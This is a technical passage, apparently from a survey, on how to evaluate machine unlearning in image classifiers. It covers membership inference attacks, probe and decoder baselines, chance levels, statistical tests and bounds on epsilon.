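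The table compares the two attacks' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. "Caught" is the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of never-seen images, so guessing would catch 1%.

| Attack and images | SCRUB: accuracy | SCRUB: caught | Sparsity: accuracy | Sparsity: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, random images of one class | 53.8% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
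| RULI, random images of one class | 53.3% | 1.7% | 51.7% | 1.4% |
| U-LiRA, vulnerable images | 62.8% | 8.6% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| RULI, vulnerable images | 65.5% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

Against SCRUB, switching to vulnerable images raised attack accuracy by 9 to 12 points, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI raised it by at most 3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of images. Against the sparsity method, RULI did slightly worse than U-LiRA on the vulnerable images.

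U-LiRA's results on random images are weaker here than in Hayes and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Naderloui and colleagues' shadow models were at least 88% accurate, while the earlier networks averaged 73%, so the shadow models probably memorised fewer details of individual images. Naderloui and colleagues also wrote their own version of U-LiRA and had only about 30 shadow scores per world instead of 128.

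RULI's accuracy also depends on whether the forget set mixes vulnerable and protected images. In a separate single run with SCRUB, RULI was right about 68% of the time on vulnerable images when the forget set also held protected ones, but only 54.5% when it held vulnerable images alone. On the protected images in the mixed set, it was right 50% of the time. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that methods which average the gradient over a batch unlearn the vulnerable images too weakly when easier ones share the batch, but they did not test this.

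RULI includes a second test, called efficacy. The attacker receives a network's output for one image and guesses whether the network unlearned that image or never saw it and unlearned nothing. For the sparsity method, the attacker was right 81.1% of the time, against 54.4% in the privacy test. The attacker could barely tell which images the method had removed, but could usually tell its networks from retrained ones.

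That is a real failure by the (ε, δ) definition, which compares whole networks, but it need not involve any trace of the forgotten image. In a related run, the sparsity method's network classified 94.8% of the retained images correctly, compared with 99.8% for the retrained network. An attacker might therefore succeed in the efficacy test just by noticing that one kind of network is generally less confident.

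The same run also showed a loss of accuracy on retained data. On vulnerable images that stayed in the training set, the retrained model was 96.2% accurate, while four unlearned models averaged 64.7%. Removing some people's unusual photographs may thus make the model less accurate on other unusual photographs that the owner meant to keep.

### The cost of shadow models

Per-example attacks take a lot of computation because every image needs scores from many networks. For each unlearning method, Hayes and colleagues needed 10,240 unlearning runs on top of the 256 original trainings. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model when there are 1,200 target images and 30 unlearned models per image. They estimate that RULI takes only 36 times as much, because each of its shadow models serves many target images at once, with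 some retained, some forgotten and some never seen. That figure seems to assume 30 shadow models, each taking 1.2 times the usual computation. Their main experiments used 90 shadow models, which at the same rate would take 108 times as much computation as training one.

Cadet and colleagues used U-LiRA, the stronger attack, only on methods that had passed an attack that needed less compute. This is a reasonable shortcut, since Hayes and colleagues found that both kinds of attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order. Cadet and colleagues' benchmark covers more than 100,000 unlearned models, five datasets and two architectures. Two methods from a 2023 unlearning competition, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, also resisted U-LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues did not test either method, so their study doesn't show how well they protect vulnerable images.

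Training fewer kinds of shadow model also reduces computation. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes an offline version of LiRA that uses only models trained without the target image. It classifies the image as a member if its score would be unusually high for an image outside the training set. The paper also reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which the model's owner can check without running an attack.

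*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, the most prominent attack that takes little compute. RMIA needs only one or two shadow models, called reference models in the paper, because it also compares the target image with other images.

1. Divide the target model's probability for the image's correct class by the average that the reference models give it.
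2. Compute the same ratio for many random images from the population.
3. Find the share of these images whose ratio the target image exceeds, by at least a factor γ if the attacker wants a stricter test.
4. Call the image a member if that share is above a threshold β.

If the target model gives an image a probability of 0.9 and the reference models average 0.6, the image's ratio is 1.5. Suppose this is higher than the ratios of 97% of the random images. With γ = 1, the image counts as a member because 97% is above the threshold β = 0.95, and the attack should wrongly flag about 5% of non-members. On CIFAR-100 with a single reference model, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. This advantage seems to depend on the attacker training few models, as *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that RMIA does no better than match LiRA when an attacker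 can train many shadow models.

Offline LiRA and RMIA were both built for ordinary models, and both detect images that a network fits unusually well. They would therefore detect image A from the start of this section. Its scaled logits of 5 when forgotten and 1 when never seen correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.731, which give an RMIA ratio of about 1.36. Image B has the opposite probabilities and a ratio of about 0.74, so RMIA would confidently classify it as a non-member. Offline LiRA would do the same, because it treats only high scores as evidence of membership, and a score of 1 is extremely low for an image that normally scores 5. Detecting overshooting requires testing for scores that are unusual in either direction.

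### Comparing the model before and after

All of these attacks query only the unlearned model, but someone who queried the original model may have kept its answers. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that comparing the two models' answers can reveal a deleted record even if the owner retrains from scratch.

Suppose a network gives an airplane picture a confidence of 0.99 before the deletion and 0.60 afterwards, and that 0.60 is typical for a network that never saw the picture. An attacker who sees only the second number learns nothing about whether the picture was used for training, but the drop suggests that it was in the training data and was later removed. Retraining can't prevent this, because the attacker also uses the original model's output. The (ε, δ) definition doesn't rule it out either, because it constrains the unlearned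 model but not what an attacker can learn from both models together.

Chen and colleagues' attacker trains shadow models on known data, then retrains each one many times, each time with a single record missing. For every deleted record and an equal number of never-used ones, the attacker saves the class probabilities from before and after retraining, then trains a classifier on both sets of probabilities or on the difference between them. The table gives the AUC of this attack and of an ordinary membership attack on the original model.

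| Target model and data | Both versions | Original model only |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
| Decision tree, income records | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.511 | 0.496 |

The DenseNet had overfitted heavily, with 94% accuracy on training images and 48% on test images, so its result may not carry over to networks that generalise better. But the decision tree was vulnerable even though it was almost as accurate on new records as on its training records. Chen and colleagues think this is because deleting one record can change a tree's structure. The attack barely beat guessing on the digits, which the network learned with almost no overfitting.

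Retained data is exposed as well. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a user who asks for some data to be deleted, then compares the model's answers on other images before and after the deletion. A network that has memorised an image stays confident about it after retraining, while its confidence in never-seen images tends to shift. The attack rescales the change in confidence, Δ, as log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)). A retained image that stays at 0.99 gets 0, and a never-seen one that falls from 0.80 to 0.55 gets −0.51. Xue and colleagues fit one normal distribution to all members and one to all non-members, so this is a population attack, although it resembles LiRA.

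Using both models, the attack was right 93.9% of the time on a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without 5% of its training data, compared with 85.8% using the unlearned model's confidence alone. Part of this gain may come from the retrained network's drop in accuracy on new images, from 81% to 67%. That drop is surprisingly large for so little missing data, and it would make never-seen images easier to spot. On photographs of house numbers, where the network's accuracy fell by less than a point, using both models still raised the attack's accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%.

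*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) combines the two aims in TC-UMIA, an attack that sorts images into forgotten, retained and never seen. It uses the probability of the correct class before and after unlearning. This probability is usually high both times for retained images, high and then lower for forgotten images, and lower both times for never-seen images. Against retraining on CIFAR-100, TC-UMIA was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a three-way version of Chen and colleagues' attack and a third for guessing.

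Fu and colleagues conclude that their attack works better against exact unlearning than against approximate methods. Their results support this for SCRUB and gradient ascent, but on two of the three datasets the attack did slightly better against the sparsity method than against retraining. More thorough forgetting leaves a bigger difference between the model before and after unlearning, which probably explains the general tendency. If the model's owner did nothing, the two versions would be identical, and comparing them could not separate forgotten images from retained ones. A high score on such an attack is therefore not evidence that the unlearned model still encodes the forget set.

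TC-UMIA uses one rule for all images. Fu and colleagues also describe a per-example version, which fits three normal curves to the change in the scaled logit. However, the algorithm they publish draws new random images in every round, so its curves describe images in general. A per-example attack would have to measure the change for the target image itself in all the shadow models.

Owners can limit these attacks by publishing only the predicted label. This effectively stopped Chen and colleagues' attack but was less effective against TC-UMIA on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, where the attack's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 62.5% in one of Fu and colleagues' experiments and to 69.2% in another. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, lowered the attack's accuracy to 35.1%, close to guessing, but also cut the network's accuracy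 on test images from 55.6% to 46.8%.

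## Chance level and the retrained baseline for each test

The chance level is the score a test gives when its input carries no information about the answer. It depends on both the test and the way the tester reports the result. For example, an accuracy of 35.1% is close to chance for Fu and colleagues' attack, which chooses among three answers, but would be well above chance for a probe that chooses among ten classes.

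| Test | Reported score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, k-NN or SVM, K equally common classes | Accuracy over all classes | 1/K |
| The same, classes of unequal size | Accuracy over all classes | Share of the largest class |
| The same | Accuracy on the forgotten class alone | No fixed value |
| Membership attack | Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Membership attack | Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 |
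| Membership attack | True-positive rate | Equal to the false-positive rate |
| Membership attack | MIA-efficacy | No fixed value |

With K equally common classes, any guessing strategy is right 1/K of the time on average, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. With unequal classes, the best guessing strategy is to always pick the largest class. If a test set has 5,000 airplanes and 1,000 images of each of the other nine classes, a decoder that always predicts "airplane" is right 35.7% of the time. Averaging the per-class accuracies brings chance back to 10%.

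Forget accuracy has no fixed chance level because a decoder can favour or ignore the forgotten class. A decoder that ignores the image and answers "airplane" 60% of the time gets 60% of airplanes right, while one that never answers "airplane" gets none right. Interpreting forget accuracy therefore also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of retained images that the decoder assigns to the forgotten class. If both figures are 60%, the decoder is not distinguishing airplanes from retained images. Few papers report the false-alarm rate, but retained accuracy puts an upper limit on it, because every false alarm is also an error on a retained image.

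If a membership attacker labels a random fraction q of both the forgotten and the never-seen images as "forgotten", its true-positive and false-positive rates both equal q, so its balanced accuracy is (q + (1 − q))/2 = 50% for any q. MIA-efficacy is the fraction of forgotten images labeled as non-members, so the same attacker scores 1 − q, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### What retrained models score

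If the owner picks the forget set at random, chance is the right target for a membership attack, but usually not for a class decoder. Gao and colleagues also fitted their probe to retrained models. The table gives the probe's forget accuracy on test images.

| Network and dataset | Classes removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
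| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% |
| Pretrained vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 98.2% | 97.7% |

These scores are high because features learned for some classes transfer to others. A network that tells birds, ships and trucks apart responds to wings, open sky and straight metal edges, and a probe given 5,000 labelled airplane images can learn the combination typical of an airplane.

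How much transfers to the forgotten classes depends on which classes remain in the training data. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 families of five, so removing one class leaves four related ones. Gao and colleagues' ten-class forget sets each consist of two whole families, so no related classes remain. The probe also has to tell the ten forgotten classes from one another. Both changes probably contribute to the fall from 85.2% to 60.9%.

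The retrained models, which never saw the forgotten CIFAR-100 class, unexpectedly did better on it than the original models, which were trained on it. Some of this may be noise, since scores for single CIFAR-100 classes have a standard deviation of 5.9 points even on the retrained models. But false alarms, where the probe labels a retained image as the forgotten class, probably contribute too. On the retrained models, the probe's retained accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 76.0% for the network's own output, a net loss of about 190 of the 9,900 images. If the probe labelled most of those as the forgotten class, it gave that label to more retained images than forgotten ones. On the original models, the net loss was only about 8 images.

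One likely mechanism is that the probe learns from training images. A retrained network fits its retained training images closely, so their features form tight clusters, while features of the forgotten class are scattered. New images of retained classes are also more scattered than the training images, so the probe may mistake some of them for the forgotten class.

A test can detect forgetting only within the gap between the original and retrained scores. That gap is 17 points for one CIFAR-10 class and 36 for 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes. For the vision transformer it is half a point, because the "retrained" version also started from ImageNet weights, so a probe can't distinguish good unlearning from none in that experiment.

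### Why two studies disagree about the baseline

Yong and colleagues fitted a probe to a ResNet-18 retrained without CIFAR-10's airplanes and recovered only 45.1% of them. Gao and colleagues recovered 77.4% with the same architecture and dataset. The choice of class can't explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

Two other differences should have made Yong and colleagues' score higher. Their network started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which should have given it more transferable features. They also scored the probe on the forget set, apparently the same images they had used to fit it, whereas Gao and colleagues used new images.

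The training of the probe is a more plausible cause. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for ten epochs by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, which is a short run with small steps. Gao and colleagues don't state their settings. If a probe starts with all its weights at zero and the classes are equally common, the first full gradient step makes each class's row proportional to

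μ_c − μ

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the class and μ is the mean over all classes. Early in training, the probe therefore behaves much like the nearest-class-centre rule. On Gao and colleagues' retrained models, that rule recovered 47.1% of the forgotten images, close to Yong and colleagues' 45.1%.

Gao and colleagues' probe lost 4.3 points of retained accuracy compared with the network's own output, while Yong and colleagues' lost only 0.5. This also suggests that Gao and colleagues' probe, which may have been trained longer, answered "airplane" more readily. If the lost accuracy came entirely from retained images labeled as the forgotten class, and each probe's scores for forgotten and retained images follow two normal curves of equal width, then both studies' results put the curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The two sets of features may therefore hold similar amounts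 of information about the forgotten class, though this calculation is rough, partly because one study used new images and the other probably did not.

An unlearned model with a probe score of 60% would be better than retraining by one of these baselines and worse by the other. A baseline is therefore only comparable to a model's score if both come from the same probe, fitted in the same way and scored on the same images.

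### Untrained networks and control tasks

A retrained model's score combines what the network learned from the other classes with what the probe can learn without that training. To separate the two, a tester can fit the same probe to a frozen network of the same design with random weights. If untrained features gave 40% and retrained features 77%, learning from the other nine classes would account for 37 points. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Yong and colleagues include this baseline.

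Language researchers have used such random baselines for longer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check to use alongside them. A probe might score well because it has learned the task itself, using the features only to identify the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented tasks that the features can't have been trained for.

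The main example is labelling words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, with 45 possible tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language network.

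| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe's extra 0.1 points are poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly, since that probe can memorise almost anything about a word. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read.

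*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best model for such a task is one that purely memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, it would have been the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other test pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels ensure the features contain nothing useful for the control task.

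*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, but applying them to images takes some care. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in one sentence and use it in another. Photographs mostly don't recur, and if each gets its own random label, any probe will be at chance on new ones. The control is then informative only when the tester scores the probe on the images used to fit it. A linear classifier with 512 features can usually split up to about 1,000 images into two arbitrary groups, so with a few hundred labelled images, a perfect score on those images means nothing.

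*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of this control that is more useful for membership tests. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than that of these controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

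For a membership attack, one could similarly shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "never seen" within each class. If the attack still beats 50% after the shuffle, it is using differences between classes.

### How large a difference has to be

A score based on n test images varies by chance with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy. At 50%, this gives 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 2.5 points for a membership test with 200 forgotten and 200 never-seen images. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an attack accuracy of 54% on those 400 images is compatible with guessing. A single CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, which gives 5 points, and a Tiny-ImageNet class has 50, which gives 7.

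Training the attack on some of the images leaves fewer for the test. Hayes and colleagues split their 400 images in half for the population attack, so each network's score had a standard error of about 3.5 points. They averaged over 5,120 networks, which makes this error negligible, but a tester with one network can't do that.

A permutation test avoids the formula and covers the fitting of the decoder as well.

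1. Fit the decoder and record its score on held-out images.
2. Shuffle the labels, fit the decoder again in exactly the same way, and record the new score.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

If nine shuffled scores match or beat the real one, the p-value is 0.01, so a score this high would be rare if the features carried no information about the labels. This is a weak finding for a class decoder, because a retrained model would almost certainly pass too. The test is more useful for membership, because a retrained model should fail it if the forgotten and never-seen images come from the same source.

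Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs. Yong and colleagues accounted for these by measuring how similar the features were in each of the 45 pairs of their ten retrained models. On the forget set, the interval for this similarity (CKA) was 0.777 to 0.836. They then resampled the ten models 10,000 times, rebuilt the interval each time, and counted how often the model under test fell outside it. A model that falls outside at least 95% of the time counts as detectably different, one that falls outside at most 5% of the time shows no detectable difference, and anything in between is inconclusive.

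Yong and colleagues checked the procedure by applying it to another retrained model. This model fell inside the interval on five of six measures, but the result on the sixth was inconclusive because the model fell outside 18% of the time. The unlearned models were nearly always outside. Yong and colleagues stress that falling inside the interval does not certify forgetting.

Ten retrained models are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. An unlearned model from the same distribution as the retrained ones would still have the highest or lowest of the eleven scores 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. Resampling the scores can't add information about rarer outcomes. To lower that figure to 5%, the tester would need 39 retrained models, or could also run the unlearning method several times, which usually takes less compute. With ten models of each kind, there are 184,756 ways to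 divide the twenty scores into two groups of ten, so a permutation test can detect much smaller differences.

Yong and colleagues computed intervals only for measures of feature geometry, so their probe baseline of 45.1% and their membership baseline have none. Gao and colleagues' standard deviations describe differences between forgotten classes, so they don't show how much retraining the same network with a new random seed would change the score.

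### From attack accuracy to ε

The result of a membership attack also gives a lower bound on ε in the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. Suppose a tester runs an attack on unlearned models and on retrained models, using the same forgotten examples. Let TPR be the share of cases in which the attack answers "forgotten" for an unlearned model, and FPR the share for a retrained model. The answer is a property of the network, so the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues state applies to it. With δ = 0,

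TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR)

The balanced accuracy a is half the sum of TPR and 1 − FPR. Adding the two inequalities gives 2a ≤ e^ε · 2(1 − a), and therefore

ε ≥ ln(a / (1 − a))

An accuracy of 55% gives ε ≥ 0.20, 70% gives ε ≥ 0.85, and 90% gives ε ≥ 2.20. If δ isn't zero, a − δ replaces a in the numerator, so δ = 0.01 lowers the bound for 70% slightly, to 0.83. Sampling error has a larger effect. For an accuracy of 70% on 400 cases, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 66%, which lowers the bound to 0.67.

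The usual membership game needs a different lower bound on ε, because the attacker sees only unlearned models and has to tell forgotten examples from never-seen ones. Compared with its rate on retrained models, the definition lets the attack answer "forgotten" up to e^ε times as often on forgotten examples and as little as e^(-ε) times as often on never-seen ones. The ratio between the two rates can then reach e^(2ε), which halves the bound. In that game, 70% accuracy implies only that ε ≥ 0.42.

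Accuracy can also hide a much larger ε, because the definition has to hold for rare confident guesses as well as for the average one. Naderloui and colleagues' attack on SCRUB was right 65.5% of the time on vulnerable images, which gives an ε of 0.32 after halving. But it identified 11.8% of the forgotten images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others, which gives an ε of 1.23, half the natural logarithm of 11.8.

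### Scores below chance

A membership attack's accuracy can fall far below 50% if the attack was trained on shadow models that have unlearned nothing, because over-forgotten images look even less like members than never-seen images do. As with the AUC, an accuracy of 30% is as informative as one of 70%.

Yong and colleagues' results probably include cases of this kind. Their membership score was 81.1% for the original model and 26.3% for the retrained one, but 4.2% after Amnesiac unlearning and 4.9% after SSD. They mark lower scores as better but don't define the score. If it is the share of the forget set that the attack classifies as members, the attack classifies fewer forgotten images as members for these two unlearned models than for the retrained model, which was never trained on them.

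Over-forgetting raises the score of an attack fitted to the unlearned model's own outputs, as it did for SCRUB before the rewind step. It also raises the score of a newly fitted decoder, which can use any unusual position of the forgotten features. If either the attack or the decoder scores clearly below chance on held-out images, the tester should suspect an error in the cross-validation.

The extreme case is leaving out one image at a time. Suppose the attack's input is useless, so it can do no better than predict the more common label. With 200 forgotten and 200 never-seen images, leaving out a forgotten one leaves 199 forgotten and 200 never-seen, so the attack wrongly predicts "never seen". Leaving out a never-seen image has the reverse effect, so the attack scores 0%, although chance is 50%.

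With five random folds, the effect is smaller. If one fold holds 45 forgotten and 35 never-seen images, the other four together hold 155 forgotten and 165 never-seen, so the attack predicts "never seen" for every image in the first fold and gets 44% of them right. Putting equal numbers of each group in every fold removes this problem. A permutation test that repeats the whole cross-validation also measures the chance level for that procedure.

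### The dispute over retraining as the standard

Gao and colleagues object to any comparison of unlearned models with retrained ones because retraining takes too much compute. The objection is serious for large models but weak for small benchmarks, where Yong and colleagues retrained ten ResNet-18 models in less than one GPU-hour in total.

A deeper objection to the retrained baseline is that an unlearning method may be unable to reach it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers models trained in stages, such as a language model that learns to follow instructions, then to refuse dangerous requests, then to solve mathematics problems. Models trained on the same datasets in different orders can end up with different weights. Many unlearning methods for language models use only gradients on the forget set, so they don't account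 for this order.

Yu and colleagues prove for linear regression that gradient ascent makes such models drift apart. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the two models' weights, then after t steps the difference is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

where the rows of X are the k forget-set inputs and η is the step size. The part of Δ₀ that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. For example, take a model with a single weight, one forget-set input equal to 1 and η = 0.05. Each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so two models that start 0.1 apart are 11.7 apart after 50 steps. If both were close to the same retrained model, they would also be close to each other, so at most one of them can match it.

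The theorem guarantees this only after enough steps, by which time gradient ascent may have ruined both models. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested five Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, changing only the position of the safety data, then unlearned that data. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. All five models forgot the safety data most slowly under gradient ascent when it had come last. Yu and colleagues did not compare these models with retrained ones, and argue from the divergence alone that such a method can't be relied on to match retraining.

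Their argument doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as NegGrad+ and SCRUB. It is also weak for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on all its data in random order, because there are no stages to rearrange. Even for that classifier, "the retrained model" is a single target only if the training procedure is fixed. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition uses the same learning algorithm for the original and retrained models. Gao and colleagues write that their retrained models followed the same settings as the originals, but their settings table lists 300 epochs for the original CIFAR-10 models and 200 for the retrained ones.

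Yong and colleagues use retraining as a diagnostic reference and don't claim it is the only valid notion of forgetting. For a large model whose owner needs to remove only some fine-tuning data, they suggest repeating the fine-tuning from the released base model without those examples. This baseline is practical to produce, but it doesn't work for data that the base model itself learned from.

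## Why decoders of the same features disagree

Different decoders tend to agree about a class that the network has trained on. On the original models that Gao and colleagues tested, the linear probe and the nearest-class-centre rule recovered the classes chosen for forgetting at rates within about a point of each other. They disagreed much more on retrained models. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, the probe recovered 77.4% of its images and the centre rule only 47.1%. With one Tiny-ImageNet class removed, the centre rule did better, recovering 71.2% to the probe's 46.4%. That probe average is noisy, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points over only five classes, but the centre rule also did better with 20 classes removed, where the standard deviations are below three points.

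The choice of decoder can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether an unlearning method worked. The table gives forget accuracy on test images, first for the probe and then for the centre rule.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class (probe / centre) | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes (probe / centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% / 94.0% | 66.1% / 65.0% |
| Retrained | 77.4% / 47.1% | 30.4% / 44.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% / 52.0% | 54.7% / 36.8% |
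| SCRUB | 74.8% / 55.3% | 56.9% / 53.5% |
| Random labels | 92.5% / 80.3% | 57.8% / 42.7% |
| SalUn | 92.6% / 93.7% | 56.5% / 39.7% |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB left less of the CIFAR-10 class than retraining did according to the probe, but more according to the centre rule. On Tiny-ImageNet, NegGrad+, random labels and SalUn looked much worse than retraining under the probe but slightly better under the centre rule.

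Some of this disagreement arises only because some decoders predict the forgotten class more readily than others. On the retrained CIFAR-10 models, the probe got 30 points more of the forgotten images right but 2.8 points fewer of the retained ones. There are nine times as many retained images, so the two decoders' accuracies over all ten classes were almost equal, at 89.2% and 88.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes removed, the centre rule gained 14 points on the forgotten images and lost 6 on the retained ones. One likely reason is that, in a retrained network, the centre of an unfamiliar class lies near the middle of feature space, as do many poorly recognised images of other classes.

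But decoders can also disagree because of how the features store the class, as some small constructed examples show.

### Class means that coincide

Suppose a network has two features, and its images fall into four tight clusters of equal size. Airplanes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and frogs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the label is the product of the two signs. Both class means are (0, 0), so the centre rule cannot separate the classes.

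A linear probe learns nothing either. Let y be 1 for airplanes and −1 for frogs, and let s = w·x + b be the probe's score. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), is a convex function of ys, so its average over the clusters is at least its value at the average of ys. For any w and b that average is zero, because the contributions of the four clusters cancel. Therefore

average loss ≥ log(1 + e⁰) = log 2 ≈ 0.693

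and a probe can reach 0.693 by ignoring the features and always answering 50%. Squared loss gives the same result, since the average of (y − s)² is 1 plus the average of s², which is lowest when s is always zero.

Even so, some lines are more accurate than guessing. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive at (1, 1) and negative at the other three clusters, so it classifies 75% of the images correctly. Its average loss is 1.00, which is worse than guessing, because the airplanes at (−1, −1) get a score of −3, far on the wrong side of the line. Fitting a probe by minimising the loss therefore won't produce this line.

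k-NN classifies every image correctly, because an image's nearest neighbours come from its own cluster. A Gaussian-kernel SVM succeeds too. With σ = 1 and one stored point of weight 1 per cluster, it scores 0.75 at the centres of the airplane clusters and −0.75 at those of the frog clusters.

An unlearning method can create a milder version of this by moving the forgotten class's mean onto a retained class's mean without matching the spread around it. Cai and colleagues made this edit, then trained detectors to separate forgotten from retained classes. The AUC was 0.546 for a linear detector, 0.584 for one with a Gaussian kernel and 0.738 for a neural network with two hidden layers. When they also matched the spread, the neural network's AUC fell to 0.541.

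### A faint signal in a quiet direction

k-NN can also be the decoder that fails. Suppose one feature is 0.1 for airplanes and −0.1 for frogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 within each class. Fifty other features have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the class. A linear probe that puts all its weight on the quiet feature is almost never wrong, because each class lies five standard deviations from the boundary.

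k-NN weighs every feature equally. The fifty noisy features contribute about 100 to the squared distance between two images, with a standard deviation of 20, whereas a difference in class contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The nearest neighbour is therefore almost as likely to be a frog as an airplane. Standardising the features would raise the class's contribution to about 3.8. With thousands of stored images, near neighbours would then usually share the test image's class, and a vote among many of them would usually be right.

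The nearest-class-centre rule is linear, but it also fails here. With 2,500 images per class, the small sampling errors in the averages of the fifty noisy features together outweigh the quiet feature, and the rule is right only about 54% of the time. A linear probe stopped after a few training steps has the same problem because it behaves much like the centre rule. So two linear decoders can disagree about a class that a linear boundary separates almost perfectly.

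Traces of the forgotten data could plausibly remain in feature directions that the network's output layer ignores. Cai and colleagues removed these directions before editing the forgotten classes. When they skipped this step, newly trained probes recovered the classes.

### A class squeezed to one point

Some unlearning methods try to destroy the differences between forgotten images. Suppose a method maps every airplane image to the origin of feature space, while the means of the nine retained classes lie at distance 1 from it, as far apart from each other as possible. The airplane images are then indistinguishable from one another, but they can still be easily distinguished from images of a retained class, such as frogs.

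A linear probe with labels for all ten classes recovers the airplanes perfectly. It can score each retained class by the dot product of the features with that class's mean, and give "airplane" a constant score of 0.5. At the origin, all the dot products are zero, so "airplane" has the highest score. At a retained class's mean, that class has the highest score, 1.

A linear probe detects nothing when its only labels are "forgotten" and "retained". The retained means average to the origin, so the two groups have the same mean. The argument from the four clusters then applies if the tester weights the groups equally. The two probes use the same features and the same kind of decoder, and differ only in their labels.

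If the method maps images of airplanes, birds and ships to the same point, any decoder must give all three the same label. It can therefore classify at most a third of them correctly on average, though it can easily detect that an image belongs to one of the forgotten classes.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, propose a method of this kind, which pushes the features of every forget-set image towards the origin. They test it and 14 other unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, by fitting a linear map from the unlearned model's features back to the original model's, using only images outside the forget set. The map largely restored forget accuracy for the other 14 methods, but not for theirs. The restored accuracy was within a few percent of the original model's according to the abstract, and within 5–15% according to the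 introduction.

A linear map gives the same output for all images with the same features, so it can't restore the differences between them. But the map never uses labels for the forgotten data. If the forget set were a single class, such as airplanes, and new images of that class also landed near the origin, a probe could learn from a few labelled examples to classify features near the origin as "airplane".

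### An encrypted label

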